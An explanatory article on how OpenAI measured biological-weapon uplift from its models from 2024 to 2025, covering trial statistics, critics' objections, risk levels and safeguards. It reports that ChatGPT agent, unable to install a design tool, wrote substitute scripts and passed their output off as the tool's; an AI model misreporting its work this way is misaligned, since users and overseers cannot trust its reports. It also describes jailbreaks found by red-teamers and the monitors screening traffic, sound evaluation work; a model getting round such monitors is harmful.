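# OpenAI's biological uplift study and its changing assessment of biological risk from its models

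## The January 2024 experiment with GPT-4

OpenAI tests how much its language models could help someone create a biological threat, meaning a pathogen or toxin for use as a weapon. The results affect which safeguards a model gets before release. In January 2024 the company reported in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". Since July 2025 it has applied the safeguards it requires for High capability, the second-highest level on its scale, to its leading models.

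Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with existing resources such as the internet. It can't be measured from a model's answers alone. By 2023 several teams had got language models to produce dangerous biological information, but much of that information is available in papers and databases online, and a person with a search engine might have done just as well. Measuring uplift therefore requires a control group that works without the model. It also requires random assignment. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) explains that people who choose to use AI may differ in skill or motivation from people who don't, and that those differences can look like an effect of the AI.

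The scale came from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a policy for severe risks that the company had published six weeks before the experiment. It set four levels, Low, Medium, High and Critical, for each of several kinds of risk, and OpenAI committed to deploying only models that scored Medium or below with their safeguards in place. For biological threats, Low meant that a model was about as useful as textbooks and search engines. OpenAI called its thresholds for the higher levels "speculative". It also published a mock scorecard with examples of evidence that might support a Low rating, two of which closely resemble the January experiment. In one, biologists with doctorates write instructions using either a search engine alone or a search engine plus GPT, and the GPT users do no better on accuracy, completeness or innovation. The other describes the same test with undergraduates.

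### The design

OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and professional wet lab experience (a wet lab is a laboratory where people handle biological material) and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly split each group into two arms of 25 people. The control arm could use the internet and what they already knew, and the other arm could also use GPT-4.

Specialists at Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, divided the creation of a biological threat into five stages (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release) and wrote a research task for each. Every participant did all five tasks as written exercises, in random order so that practice would not favour any one task. Sessions could last up to five hours. The median participant took about three, and only two people ran out of time.

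To keep AI out of the control arms, OpenAI warned participants that it would disqualify anyone who used generative AI, including the AI answers that search engines had begun to offer. A proctor in the room also watched the experts' screens. Keeping AI out has since become harder. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, warns that control participants can now encounter AI through search engines and AI-written web pages even if they never open a chatbot.

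The two treatment arms used different models. Experts used a restricted research version that answers dangerous questions, while students used the standard GPT-4, which sometimes refused. By OpenAI's rough count, about 10% of the students' conversations contained a refusal, compared with about 1% of the experts'. OpenAI kept the research version from the students for security reasons. As a result, any difference between the groups could be due to the experts' greater training or to their use of a model that refused less often. OpenAI also never tested the combination that matters most for novice misuse, a person with little training using a model that doesn't refuse.

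OpenAI analyzed five measures. Accuracy was whether an answer contained all the key steps. Completeness was whether it contained the details needed to carry them out, including tacit knowledge, which people usually learn by doing. Innovation was whether the participant found a new approach. A Gryphon expert with a doctorate in virology scored these three from 1 to 10 against a rubric, without knowing which arm an answer came from. A second expert confirmed the scores, and an automated grader checked them again. The other two measures were the time taken and the participant's own rating of the difficulty.

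### The results and the correction

| Measure | Experts with GPT-4, against internet only | Students with GPT-4, against internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (1–10) | +0.88 | +0.25 |
| Completeness (1–10) | +0.82 | +0.41 |
| Innovation (1–10) | no trend, low scores throughout | no trend, low scores throughout |
| Time taken | no evidence of a saving | no evidence of a saving |
| Self-rated difficulty | no significant difference | no significant difference |

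OpenAI cautions that some of the gain in completeness may reflect how much participants wrote down rather than how much they found, since language models write at length, while people searching the web often find details without noting them down. However, participants in the treatment arms were free to ignore GPT-4, and a small fraction did, which pulls the measured effect towards zero.

OpenAI also counted how many people scored 8 or more for accuracy on each task, its chosen threshold for increased concern. More people reached that score with GPT-4 on almost every task, but the differences in these counts and in the average scores were not statistically significant.

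A significance test gives the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the model made no difference. By convention, researchers call a result significant when that probability is below 5%. This threshold works for one test, but ten independent tests of a model that makes no difference have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so with ten tests the probability for each result must be below 0.5%.

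OpenAI ran one-sided t-tests on every measure for each task and each group of participants. These tests compare two averages and check only for improvement. OpenAI divided the significance threshold to account for the number of tests, but does not state the number it divided by. Five measures, five tasks and two groups would make fifty tests, which would lower a 5% threshold to 0.1%. OpenAI got the same result with a rank-based test.

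The Bonferroni correction sets a stricter threshold, which reduces false alarms but misses more real effects. It misses more than necessary when the test results tend to move together, as they do here because the same people did all five tasks. The lecture notes *Multiple testing* (2026) point out that with strong positive dependence, Bonferroni's true rate of false alarms falls well below the intended 5%, so researchers lose statistical power without needing the extra protection. Holm's procedure is slightly more complicated but never worse, and methods based on resampling the data can do better still.

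In footnote C, OpenAI writes that if it had assessed only total accuracy, and so had not adjusted for multiple comparisons, "this difference would be statistically significant". OpenAI doesn't say which difference it means, but it is most likely the one for the experts or for both groups pooled. With 25 people per arm, the students' gain of 0.25 would pass a one-sided test only if their average scores had a standard deviation of at most about half a point, which would be remarkably uniform. The experts' gain of 0.88 would pass with a standard deviation of up to about 1.9 points.

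### Marcus's objection

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, called the footnote "extremely dubious" and the correction unnecessary. He argued that the Bonferroni correction is meant for researchers who search through many unrelated comparisons without a hypothesis and report whichever one turns out significant. OpenAI started with a hypothesis, that access to a language model makes people more accurate. Testing it required only one comparison, which by OpenAI's own account was significant. Marcus thought the mistake was probably innocent, but it understated a risk.

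He is right on the central point. *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections* (Rubin, 2024) explains that a researcher who uses a single test to decide a single hypothesis needs no correction, however many other such decisions the same study includes. The researcher does need one when several tests each offer a chance to reject one joint hypothesis. "GPT-4 makes experts more accurate overall" is a single hypothesis, while "GPT-4 helps somebody with something" is joint because any of fifty comparisons could count as proof.

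It is less clear that overall accuracy was the only hypothesis chosen in advance. OpenAI mentions no preregistration (a dated public statement of which test will decide the matter), and the December scorecard had listed accuracy, completeness and innovation side by side for two groups of people. A reader who chooses accuracy after seeing the table is influenced by the results. Correcting for all six totals (three measures, two groups) would be a fair compromise and would lower the significance threshold from 5% to about 0.8%. OpenAI's text gives no p-value for total accuracy, so readers can't tell from it whether the result falls below 0.8% or only just below 5%. Marcus also complained about this and said that OpenAI had not named its test, though the appendix does name the tests.

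Marcus's supporting numbers are weaker than his main argument. Among the experts, he noted, more people reached 8 out of 10 with GPT-4 than without it on each of the five tasks, and the chance of five coins all landing heads is 1 in 32, or about 3%. Unlike coin flips, though, the five results are not independent, because the same 25 people in each arm did all five tasks. If the treatment arm included a few more capable or more patient biologists by chance, all five results would tilt its way. If, for illustration, people's scores on any two tasks have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that the arm averages favour GPT-4 on all five tasks when it has no effect is 1 in 6. The same problem affects a remark he quotes from a colleague, that nine of ten comparisons across the two groups pointed the same way.

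He also drew attention to the formulation task, where experts with GPT-4 were four times as likely to reach the mark: 4 of 25 did, compared with 1 of 25 without it. If the model has no effect, the one-sided probability of a split at least this lopsided is about 0.17 by Fisher's exact test, which is designed for small counts. A rough 95% interval for the ratio runs from about one half to over thirty, so the data hardly constrain it. Formulation was also singled out from five tasks because its result looked striking, which calls for a correction for multiple tests.

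What Marcus asks for at the end is sensible: a larger group of experts and a single preregistered test.

### What 25 people per arm can detect

Marcus made a further point that survives any argument over Bonferroni. Failing to find a significant difference doesn't show that there is none, and with arms this small the failure says little. How little can be worked out. Statisticians measure an effect in standard deviations, the typical spread of scores between people. With *n* people per arm, the smallest effect that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

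$$d = (z_{1-\alpha} + z_{0.80})\sqrt{2/n}$$

where α is the significance bar and the *z* terms are the matching points on the normal curve. For 25 people per arm and an uncorrected one-sided bar of 5%, that is (1.64 + 0.84) × 0.283, or about 0.7. The other rows below use the same formula with corrected bars. They are illustrations, given that the number of tests is unknown.

| Tests corrected for | Bar for each test | Smallest effect with an 80% chance of detection | Chance of detecting a true effect of 0.5 |
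|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.70 SD | about 55% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.97 SD | about 21% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 1.11 SD | about 9% |

A true effect of about 0.5 standard deviations is quite plausible if footnote C refers to the experts. In that case, their observed gain in total accuracy must have been at least about 0.47 standard deviations, because a smaller gain would not have been significant even before correction for multiple tests. After correction for ten tests, a study of this design would miss a true effect of about that size roughly four times in five. Detecting it reliably at the same threshold would have taken about 94 people per arm.

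The headline phrase "at most a mild uplift" is also weakened, because it claims an upper limit and the upper limit of the data is well above 0.88 points. If the experts' result only just passed the uncorrected test, the 95% interval around it would run from about −0.2 to 1.9 points. The experiment cannot show whether a gain of nearly two points in ten would still be mild.

Readers outside the company still found the result reassuring. *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats Is a Lesson*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, cited it as evidence that earlier alarm had been premature. It also cited a red-team study from the same period by the research organisation RAND. That study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), also found no statistically significant difference. Two small studies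 that each fail to detect an effect are weak evidence against a moderate one. The same reasoning still appears in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which acknowledges wide uncertainty in its trial of 20 participants but then concludes that neither of the two models it compared offers novices material uplift.

### Walsh's criticisms

Matthew Walsh (2024) focused in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* more on what the participants had done than on the statistics. They had looked up information and written it down, but nobody had grown, prepared or released anything, so even "mild uplift in biological threat creation" overstated what OpenAI had measured. OpenAI concedes most of this. Its staff found step-by-step methods and troubleshooting advice more easily online than they had expected, and because bioterrorism has stayed rare, they inferred that laboratory access or expertise is the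 likelier bottleneck. If so, a test of information access could miss the help that matters, which is why *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) and other later trials had participants do laboratory work.

Walsh also noted that a participant who missed an early step got no credit for later steps in that part of the answer, even correct ones. OpenAI's reason was that failure at a basic step would block everything after it in practice. That is a fair way to judge whether someone would succeed, but it makes the score a poor measure of how much a model helps. If a model were excellent on the later steps but no use on the first, its users would score about the same as people who knew nothing. A model that only reminded people of the first step could look very helpful, because they would then get credit for later steps they could already do. The averages of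 0.88 and 0.25 don't distinguish these cases, and Walsh suggested that researchers look at where participants failed and why.

His objection that the experiment used "just one threat scenario", and so might not generalise, is mistaken as he put it. OpenAI gave each of the five tasks a different biological agent and a different process so that nobody could combine the answers into a usable plan. The results still might not generalise, though, because each stage was tested with only one agent. A high score on formulation might reflect the stage or the particular agent, and no participant had to carry one plan from beginning to end.

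Finally, OpenAI designed, paid for and published a test of its own product. Walsh said that "a perceived conflict of interest will linger" over company-funded studies whose results inform regulation or public opinion, and Marcus stressed that the paper had not been peer reviewed. Neither alleged manipulation, and footnote C suggests that OpenAI was not trying to hide an inconvenient result. But independent researchers could not easily have run this experiment, because OpenAI controlled access to the model without refusals.

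### What OpenAI conceded

OpenAI's own list of limitations includes much of the criticism of the study. The sample was large enough to detect "only very large effect sizes". OpenAI kept it small partly because of cost and partly because every run of such a study teaches more people about biological threats. The students, with a median age of 25, were more educated and experienced than intended, and OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions about students in general. Students with access to GPT-4 also spent appreciable time trying to get past its refusals. The model had no browsing or data-analysis tools, which could have made it noticeably more useful. All participants worked alone, and none attempted a novel threat.

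The harder admission was that OpenAI did not know what result would have worried it. It had built the experiment as a tripwire, an early signal that a model calls for caution, without a figure for how much extra access to information would be dangerous. The December scorecard offered only placeholders where the percentages should go, and OpenAI's write-up of the experiment assigns GPT-4 no level on the framework's scale. Later researchers have tried to fix a number in advance. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study led from Amazon, count uplift as material only if it is significant after Bonferroni correction and also amounts to at least 10% of the measure's range. On a scale from 1 to 10 that means 0.9 points. The experts' gain of 0.88 falls just short, which mostly goes to show how much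 hangs on where somebody draws the line. (Gupta and colleagues list OpenAI's experiment among studies without control groups or randomisation. It had both.)

OpenAI also questioned the statistical methods it had used. It wrote that standard methods aim to limit false positives, but that a false negative may do far more harm when testing a model for catastrophic risk. There are good reasons for strictness in most research, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance threshold of 0.5% for new causal claims about AI, ten times stricter than the usual one. But in a test for catastrophic risk, a false alarm leads to further testing and perhaps a delayed release, while a missed signal could let a dangerous model out. By that reasoning, the uncorrected result in footnote C justified at least a larger trial. OpenAI said it would use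 the data to work out how many participants the next version needed.

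## From Low to Medium: GPT-4o and o1 in 2024

Under the first Preparedness Framework, a model counted as Medium for biological threats if it gave experts meaningful help in creating a known threat. It counted as High if it could enable someone with only basic training, such as an introductory university biology course, to create one. A model that enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat also counted as High.

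The line between Low and Medium had little practical effect, because OpenAI could release a Medium model without adding safeguards. OpenAI could also keep developing a High model, but had to bring its rating down before release. If OpenAI wrongly rated a High model Medium, the public could get a model that helps novices but lacks the protection the framework called for.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the test results and chose the risk level. OpenAI published many of those results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, but the 2024 cards don't state which biology scores would have changed a rating.

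### GPT-4o's Low rating

For its *GPT-4o System Card*, published in August 2024, OpenAI ran a new version of the January experiment. Experts and novices again answered questions about the five stages of creating a threat. OpenAI randomly assigned participants in each group to one of three arms: the internet, the standard GPT-4o, or a research version without refusals. The new design therefore included novices using a model that doesn't refuse, which the January experiment had not tested.

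The results are hard to use because OpenAI shows the pass rates only in a chart, and the accompanying text gives no scores, number of participants or significance test. Luca Righetti, who worked at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy and wrote in a personal capacity, estimated pass rates of 20–30% for novices with the internet, 50–70% for novices with GPT-4o, and 30–50% for experts with the internet. A forum post also titled *GPT-4o System Card* likewise describes a clear boost that OpenAI did not state, and calls it puzzling that novices scored about as well as experts.

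If Righetti's figures are right, novices with the model did better on paper than experts without it. OpenAI still rated GPT-4o Low, explaining only that the model didn't advance threat creation enough to reach Medium. The framework's wording gives that rating some support, because Medium depended on whether experts became better at creating a threat, and novices answering more questions correctly isn't evidence of that. OpenAI had also written in January that access to information isn't enough to create a biological threat. But that argument would also apply to its next model, which OpenAI rated Medium a month after GPT-4o's rating, even though it had tested that model only on paper and on computers too.

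### Why o1-preview and o1 were Medium

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, both trained to reason at length before answering. In the September edition of its *o1 System Card*, OpenAI (2024) rated both models Medium because they "can help experts with the operational planning of reproducing a known biological threat". It gave the full o1 model the same rating in December.

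o1-preview differed most clearly from GPT-4o in direct comparisons with human experts. OpenAI showed 44 biology experts pairs of answers to the long-form questions, one from a model and one from a human expert, and asked which was better. The human answers were drawn from the three best that experts with internet access had written during the GPT-4o study, and OpenAI reformatted them so that style wouldn't reveal the source. On accuracy, the judges preferred GPT-4o's answer over the expert's 51.5% of the time and o1-preview's 72% of the time.

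For the December edition of the *o1 System Card*, OpenAI (2024) repeated the exercise with 46 judges. They preferred the answers from the version of o1 without refusals in 75% of comparisons on accuracy, 69% on ease of understanding and 80% on ease of carrying out the procedure in a laboratory. The judges based the last rating on reading the procedures, not trying them.

OpenAI also had six biology experts use o1 for a week while answering the same kind of question. All six said it sped up their search, and two said it significantly helped them find information they wouldn't have found online. The model also sometimes made up details. OpenAI describes no comparison group, so we know only what the experts thought of the model.

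OpenAI used o1-preview to grade the models' own long-form answers. The o1 models did well on acquisition, magnification, formulation and release, often far better than GPT-4o, and every model did poorly on ideation. OpenAI had checked the grader against a biosecurity expert and adjusted it, but o1-preview was still grading its own answers and those of closely related models, which could have raised their scores.

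All this is reasonable evidence for Medium. Whether o1 belonged at High was harder to settle. OpenAI gave one reason for not rating it High, that creating a threat "requires hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace". To assess the other route to High, help with novel threats, OpenAI brought in specialists from Signature Science, a company that works on national security and the life sciences. They tried 34 scenarios with a version of o1 that did not refuse requests, and rated 22 Medium and 12 Low. They found that it gave no significant help in designing threats that were both new and feasible.

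OpenAI strengthened its safeguards for o1, although the Medium rating did not require new ones. It filtered sensitive material out of the training data, wrote new refusal policies and increased its monitoring for misuse.

### Righetti's two questions

Righetti examined the claim about laboratory skills soon after the release of o1-preview. He asked what kind of test could show that a model can't help a novice in the laboratory. The test must be clearly easier than helping a novice, because a model that fails a harder test might still be able to help. The model must also clearly fail the test, since passing it would not rule out that the model can help.

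In September OpenAI was still developing a laboratory evaluation with Los Alamos National Laboratory. In the meantime it used multiple-choice tests as early indicators. Righetti asked his two questions about three of these tests.

ProtocolQA tests whether a model can fix common laboratory procedures that contain deliberate errors. Righetti thought it was easier than real laboratory work, partly because the right answer is always among the options, so a clear failure would have been informative. But o1-preview didn't fail, and OpenAI reported a score of 81% for the final version. The benchmark's creators had recorded about 79% for human experts with internet access, which OpenAI didn't mention. With only 108 questions, the two-point gap could easily be due to chance.

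The second test, which OpenAI built with Gryphon Scientific, covers tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. Its questions are meant to be obscure to anyone who hasn't worked in the field or tried the procedure. Righetti considered it harder than ProtocolQA and thought a clear failure could be decent evidence. OpenAI reported about 69% for o1-preview without refusals but gave no score for human experts, so it was unclear whether that score was a failure. He added that some well-known benchmarks contain so many disputed questions that even the best experts might score only about 70%.

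This test also does little to separate a Medium model from a Low one. o1-preview scored 69.1% and GPT-4o scored 66.7%, a lead that OpenAI called "non-trivial". A month earlier, OpenAI had reported 69% for GPT-4o, based on the model's most common answer over 10 attempts, while the September test used 32.

On the third test, Cloning Scenarios, o1-preview did fall short of experts, scoring 39% to their 60%. Random guessing would give 20%. The questions concern multi-step work with DNA, and experts need specialised software and 10 to 60 minutes for each one. The test is a poor way to rule out risk, because it may well be harder than helping a novice, and some biological threats don't involve this kind of work at all. The score is also imprecise because OpenAI used only 33 questions. A score of 39% means 13 correct answers, and a simple 95% interval runs from about 23% to 56%.

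Righetti didn't conclude that o1-preview was High. He wrote that he couldn't tell from these tests, and that he didn't know whether OpenAI could either. On the September evidence he was right. The model matched experts on the easy test, OpenAI gave no human score for the second, and the test it failed may have been too hard to count. (Open Philanthropy had funded both ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios, so he was arguing against a use of benchmarks that his own employer had paid for.)

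### The harder tests in December

By December OpenAI had expert scores for two of its own tests and had added harder questions. It no longer listed Cloning Scenarios among its biology tests.

| Test | Format | o1 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Multiple choice | Between 57% and 80% | Median 57%, consensus 80% |
| ProtocolQA | Open-ended | Below 42% | Median 42%, consensus 57% |
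| BioLP-Bench (laboratory troubleshooting) | Short answer | 33–34% | Average 38.4% |
| Virology troubleshooting, with images | Multiple choice | 59% | No figure given |

The open-ended ProtocolQA is the best evidence for OpenAI's position. OpenAI took the same 108 questions, removed the answer options and gave them to 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience. Every model scored below the median scientist. The text gives no exact score for o1, but the *o3-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reported 23% for the released o3-mini and described this as similar to o1 and o1-preview. If so, removing the options cut o1-preview's score from 81% to somewhere in the twenties. The human score fell from about 79% to 42%, though the two figures come from different groups of experts. Much of o1-preview's apparent parity with experts in September had depended on multiple-choice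 answers.

This comes close to passing Righetti's test. The procedures are common, the errors are glaring, and the models clearly did worse than scientists.

The tacit-knowledge results suggest the opposite. The new expert scores resolved one of Righetti's worries, because the experts' consensus score of 80% showed that disputed questions didn't limit scores to about 70%. But they confirmed his larger worry, because all the models in the December comparison beat the median expert on tacit knowledge. o1 and o1-preview also scored above 63%, which OpenAI later gave as the 80th percentile for experts with doctorates, though they scored below the experts' consensus.

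On BioLP-Bench the gap was about five points, too small to call a clear failure. The benchmark's developer has said that the "experts" behind the 38.4% were graduate students, because he couldn't afford more senior scientists. He found it worrying that models with similar scores on ProtocolQA could differ by a factor of two on BioLP-Bench, although both benchmarks are supposed to measure troubleshooting. In the virology test, o1 scored 18 points above GPT-4o. OpenAI gave no human score, but in January 2025 it reported that all the models it plotted, including o1, scored above the average human.

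A more basic problem with comparing models to experts is that the High risk level was about novices, and none of the biology tests OpenAI reported for o1 measured how well novices did with its help. A model that troubleshoots worse than a scientist with a doctorate could still greatly help a beginner who can't troubleshoot at all. The GPT-4o study suggests that a model's own score can be misleading. Righetti noted that GPT-4o seemed to score close to zero when it answered the long-form questions alone, yet novices who used it appeared to more than double their scores. OpenAI may have changed the questions or the grading in between, so the two results aren't strictly comparable.

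OpenAI also warned that its evaluations gave only a lower bound on risk, because better prompting, further training or weeks of practice with a model could bring out abilities that the tests had missed. The warning is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the unqualified statement in the same document that the models "do not enable non-experts to create biological threats". A lower bound can show that a model is at least Medium, but it can't rule out High.

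### The dispute over tacit knowledge

The scores rest on the assumption that laboratory skill is a real barrier and that text can't convey it. Brent and McKelvey (2025) reject this assumption in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND paper. They argue that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier create a false sense of security. Their main historical case is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They also cite past efforts to document the steps for producing viruses. From these examples, they list what makes a technical project succeed and argue that language models can put those elements into words.

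They then discussed a demanding virology procedure with three models from 2024, including GPT-4o. They judged the models' instructions accurate and concluded that such models can already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. If they are right, OpenAI's Low rating for GPT-4o was badly wrong, and o1 should have been rated High.

The paper seriously challenges the assumption, but its evidence is weaker than its conclusion. Making an explosive is chemistry, and success at it doesn't show that growing and handling a pathogen is equally easy to learn from instructions. One success also doesn't show how many people tried and failed. The conversations show that the models could describe a procedure correctly, but the two sides disagree about whether a novice could follow the description.

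### The government test of o1

The US and UK AI Safety Institutes, both government bodies, tested o1 before its release. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, published by the US standards agency NIST on 18 December 2024, includes only the US institute's biology findings because the UK institute chose not to publish its own at that time. On multiple-choice questions about biology research tasks, o1 did about as well as the best of four earlier models: o1-preview, GPT-4o and two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

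With access to bioinformatics software, o1 did better, especially on questions about DNA and protein sequences. Righetti had argued that o1-preview might do better on Cloning Scenarios with the software that human experts use. An earlier American pilot had given o1-preview tools and found no clear effect on that test, although the tools helped on another. The o1 result shows that testing a model without tools can understate its ability in at least some biological work.

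The institutes compared o1 with other models and made no claim about how it compared with human experts or about OpenAI's risk levels. They called the findings preliminary because they had limited time and the version they received had trouble using tools. The results are therefore not evidence for or against the Medium rating.

### o3-mini and the word "yet"

OpenAI rated o3-mini Medium in January 2025 with almost the same explanation as for o1, but added the word "yet" to its statement that creating a threat requires laboratory skills that the models "cannot yet replace".

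The scores had changed little. o3-mini reached the 38.4% expert average on BioLP-Bench, and all the models performed about equally on the tacit-knowledge test. Of seven experts who spent a week with o3-mini, four said it gave them information they wouldn't have found online, compared with two of six for o1. OpenAI also said that models without refusals could already pull together the kind of information the long-form questions asked for "quite well", so those questions were approaching saturation, the point at which models score too high for a test to distinguish them.

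## Why OpenAI has treated models as High since ChatGPT agent

In February 2025 OpenAI released deep research, a tool that browses the web and writes long reports. OpenAI rated its biological risk Medium but warned that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. It then rewrote the framework that defines High. In July it released ChatGPT agent, which added a browser the model can operate and a terminal where it can run code. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High.

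### The second framework and the June warning

The second Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, dropped the Low and Medium levels and kept High and Critical. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) restates the definition of High in a footnote as a model that "could provide meaningful assistance to novice actors with basic relevant training" and so enable them to create biological or chemical threats. Under the first framework, a model could also reach High by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat, but the second framework removed that criterion. A model now reaches Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention.

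The second framework also changed the condition for release. The first required OpenAI to bring a High model's rating down to Medium before deploying it. Under the second, OpenAI can release a model that is still rated High once it is confident that safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. The Safety Advisory Group assesses the remaining risk and advises the company's leadership, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

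OpenAI placed o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models from the same month, below High, though o3 came close on one test. OpenAI first reported that o3, with browsing and without refusals, scored 43% on the open-ended version of ProtocolQA, compared with 42% for the median scientist. It later lowered o3's score after doing more to exclude answers the model might have found online.

On 18 June OpenAI announced that it expected upcoming models to reach High. It said it would not wait for a biological attack before deciding how strong its safeguards should be. Its assessments, it admitted, rest on assumptions about how someone would make a weapon that are hard to test, and they can't predict real misuse. Access to laboratories and materials was still a barrier, though not an absolute one. (Reporting the warning, Fortune (2025) called High the company's highest risk tier, but Critical is above it.)

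### What the tests of ChatGPT agent found

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July. OpenAI says in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it has no "definitive evidence" that the model could give a beginner real help in causing severe biological harm. As a precaution, it still treats the model as High.

OpenAI's own tests showed no jump in capability with ChatGPT agent. It scored higher than earlier models on open-ended ProtocolQA but still below the median scientist. On virology troubleshooting it did no better than its predecessors, which had already beaten the average human score of 40%. On tacit knowledge it still scored between the 80th-percentile expert and the experts' consensus. Results on the long-form questions had changed the most since 2024, when every model did poorly on ideation. With browsing, both the agent and o3 scored above 20% on all five stages.

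Eight staff members at SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, used a version of the agent without refusals. They judged it about equal to o3, except on tasks that require finding and combining many sources, where it was better in ways they thought would be particularly useful to a malicious user. They gave it ten very hard questions that depend on searching the literature and that o3 usually gets wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5 over ten runs.

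That result is some evidence that the agent is better than o3, but it is weak. If the agent were no better than o3 and all ten questions were equally hard, it would still get four or more right about one time in twenty. SecureBio had also picked questions that o3 tends to fail, which lowers o3's score in the comparison. SecureBio also found that the agent wrote nearly perfect code for a common DNA assembly task, but when it couldn't install a biological design tool, it wrote substitute scripts and passed off their output as the tool's.

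OpenAI also asked seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with the agent. The experts rated its success at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it would most help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, because these people already have laboratory experience and judgement. Beginners would still need practical skills. The agent also got details wrong, and these errors could waste months of a partly experienced person's work and thousands of dollars. This is evidence that the agent helps people with some training, but the High threshold concerns novices.

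### The trial with novices

OpenAI did run a trial with novices, but lists it among its tests of safeguards. A contractor recruited people with backgrounds in science and engineering fields other than biology. Each took two one-hour written quizzes, one about a toxin and the other about a pathogen. They could use search engines and other ordinary resources for both quizzes, and could also use ChatGPT agent for one of them.

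| Quiz | Without the agent | With the agent | Difference (rough 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxin | 44.7% (38 people) | 50.5% (48 people) | +5.8 points (−3 to +15) |
| Pathogen | 37.8% (48 people) | 36.9% (33 people) | −0.9 points (−13 to +11) |

The intervals in the last column follow from the averages and margins that OpenAI published, treating the groups as independent.

OpenAI tested whether the agent raised scores by more than 0.6 standard deviations, which it called a large effect, rather than the usual question of whether the agent made any difference. It reports p-values of 0.95 for the toxin and 0.99 for the pathogen. A p-value of 0.95 means that if the true effect were exactly 0.6 standard deviations, about 95% of such trials would show a bigger gain than the toxin trial did. That is fairly good evidence against an effect so large, and the pathogen result is stronger evidence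 still.

The trial does not rule out a moderate effect. The toxin interval extends to a gain of nearly 15 points, and a true effect of half a standard deviation, about what the experts may have gained in January 2024, would not have counted as large here. Yet later in the card OpenAI cites this trial as showing that novices "were unable to gain significant uplift", which is more than the test can support.

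The design has other weaknesses. OpenAI doesn't mention random assignment, and participants seem to have taken the quiz with the agent second, when they were more practised or more tired. Most importantly, participants used a near-final version of the product, which was trained to refuse dangerous requests, so the scores measure the model and its safeguards together. A matching trial of the agent without refusals would have come closer to testing whether the model itself was High, but OpenAI doesn't report one.

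### Acting without proof

OpenAI argued that its earlier models were already on the cusp of High and that ChatGPT agent was a little better. Each recent improvement might look minor, but enough of them could move a model over the threshold. If OpenAI had only asked whether each model was much more dangerous than the last, it might never have designated one as High.

The decision also fits OpenAI's January 2024 view that false negatives were the worse error. But OpenAI didn't state which results would have kept the agent below High, so outsiders couldn't check the decision against the scores. OpenAI has since published thresholds for its tests, and the agent would have fallen short on both tests that allow a comparison, open-ended ProtocolQA and tacit knowledge. Treating the agent as High was therefore a precaution that the test scores alone would not have required.

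### The safeguards

OpenAI trained the agent to refuse all requests for help with weapons and to withhold detailed, actionable help on dual-use biology, which could serve medicine or a weapon. Two automated monitors cover all of the agent's traffic. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a reasoning model then decides whether the content is safe to show. OpenAI also scans for accounts that seek dangerous help, bans them after automated and human review, and may notify the police in extreme cases. Security controls protect the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because anyone who stole them could run the model without the monitors.

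OpenAI designed these measures for novices, as the High threshold requires, and also for experts working on known threats. Under the first framework, helping such experts was enough only for a Medium rating.

No single safeguard was close to perfect. On difficult prompts that biologists wrote to elicit dangerous answers, the model alone responded safely 87.9% of the time, compared with 77.9% for o4-mini. On a different set of hard cases, the reasoning monitor caught 83.8% of the content it should have flagged. The share that gets past both could be higher than the roughly 2% found by multiplying their failure rates, because a prompt that gets past the model may be more likely than average to get past the monitor too.

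OpenAI had outsiders attack the whole system before release. The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks, each of which worked on many dangerous requests, and OpenAI patched all seven. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, found three partial weaknesses in 40 hours and judged the agent more resistant than comparable models it had tested. OpenAI acknowledged that someone might find another universal attack after release. It considered the remaining risk acceptable because causing harm would probably take weeks or months of persistent use, which would give the company time to notice.

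### Outside reactions

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, pointed out that the agent had scored much like o3. He concluded that safety now depended on OpenAI's safeguards and no longer on the model's lack of ability. For biology, this accurately describes OpenAI's position. In 2024 the company had argued that o1 could not replace hands-on laboratory skills, but in July 2025 it made no such claim for the agent and instead argued that users could not get dangerous help from it. Attacks on the agent's safeguards are therefore better evidence of whether it was safe than its biology scores.

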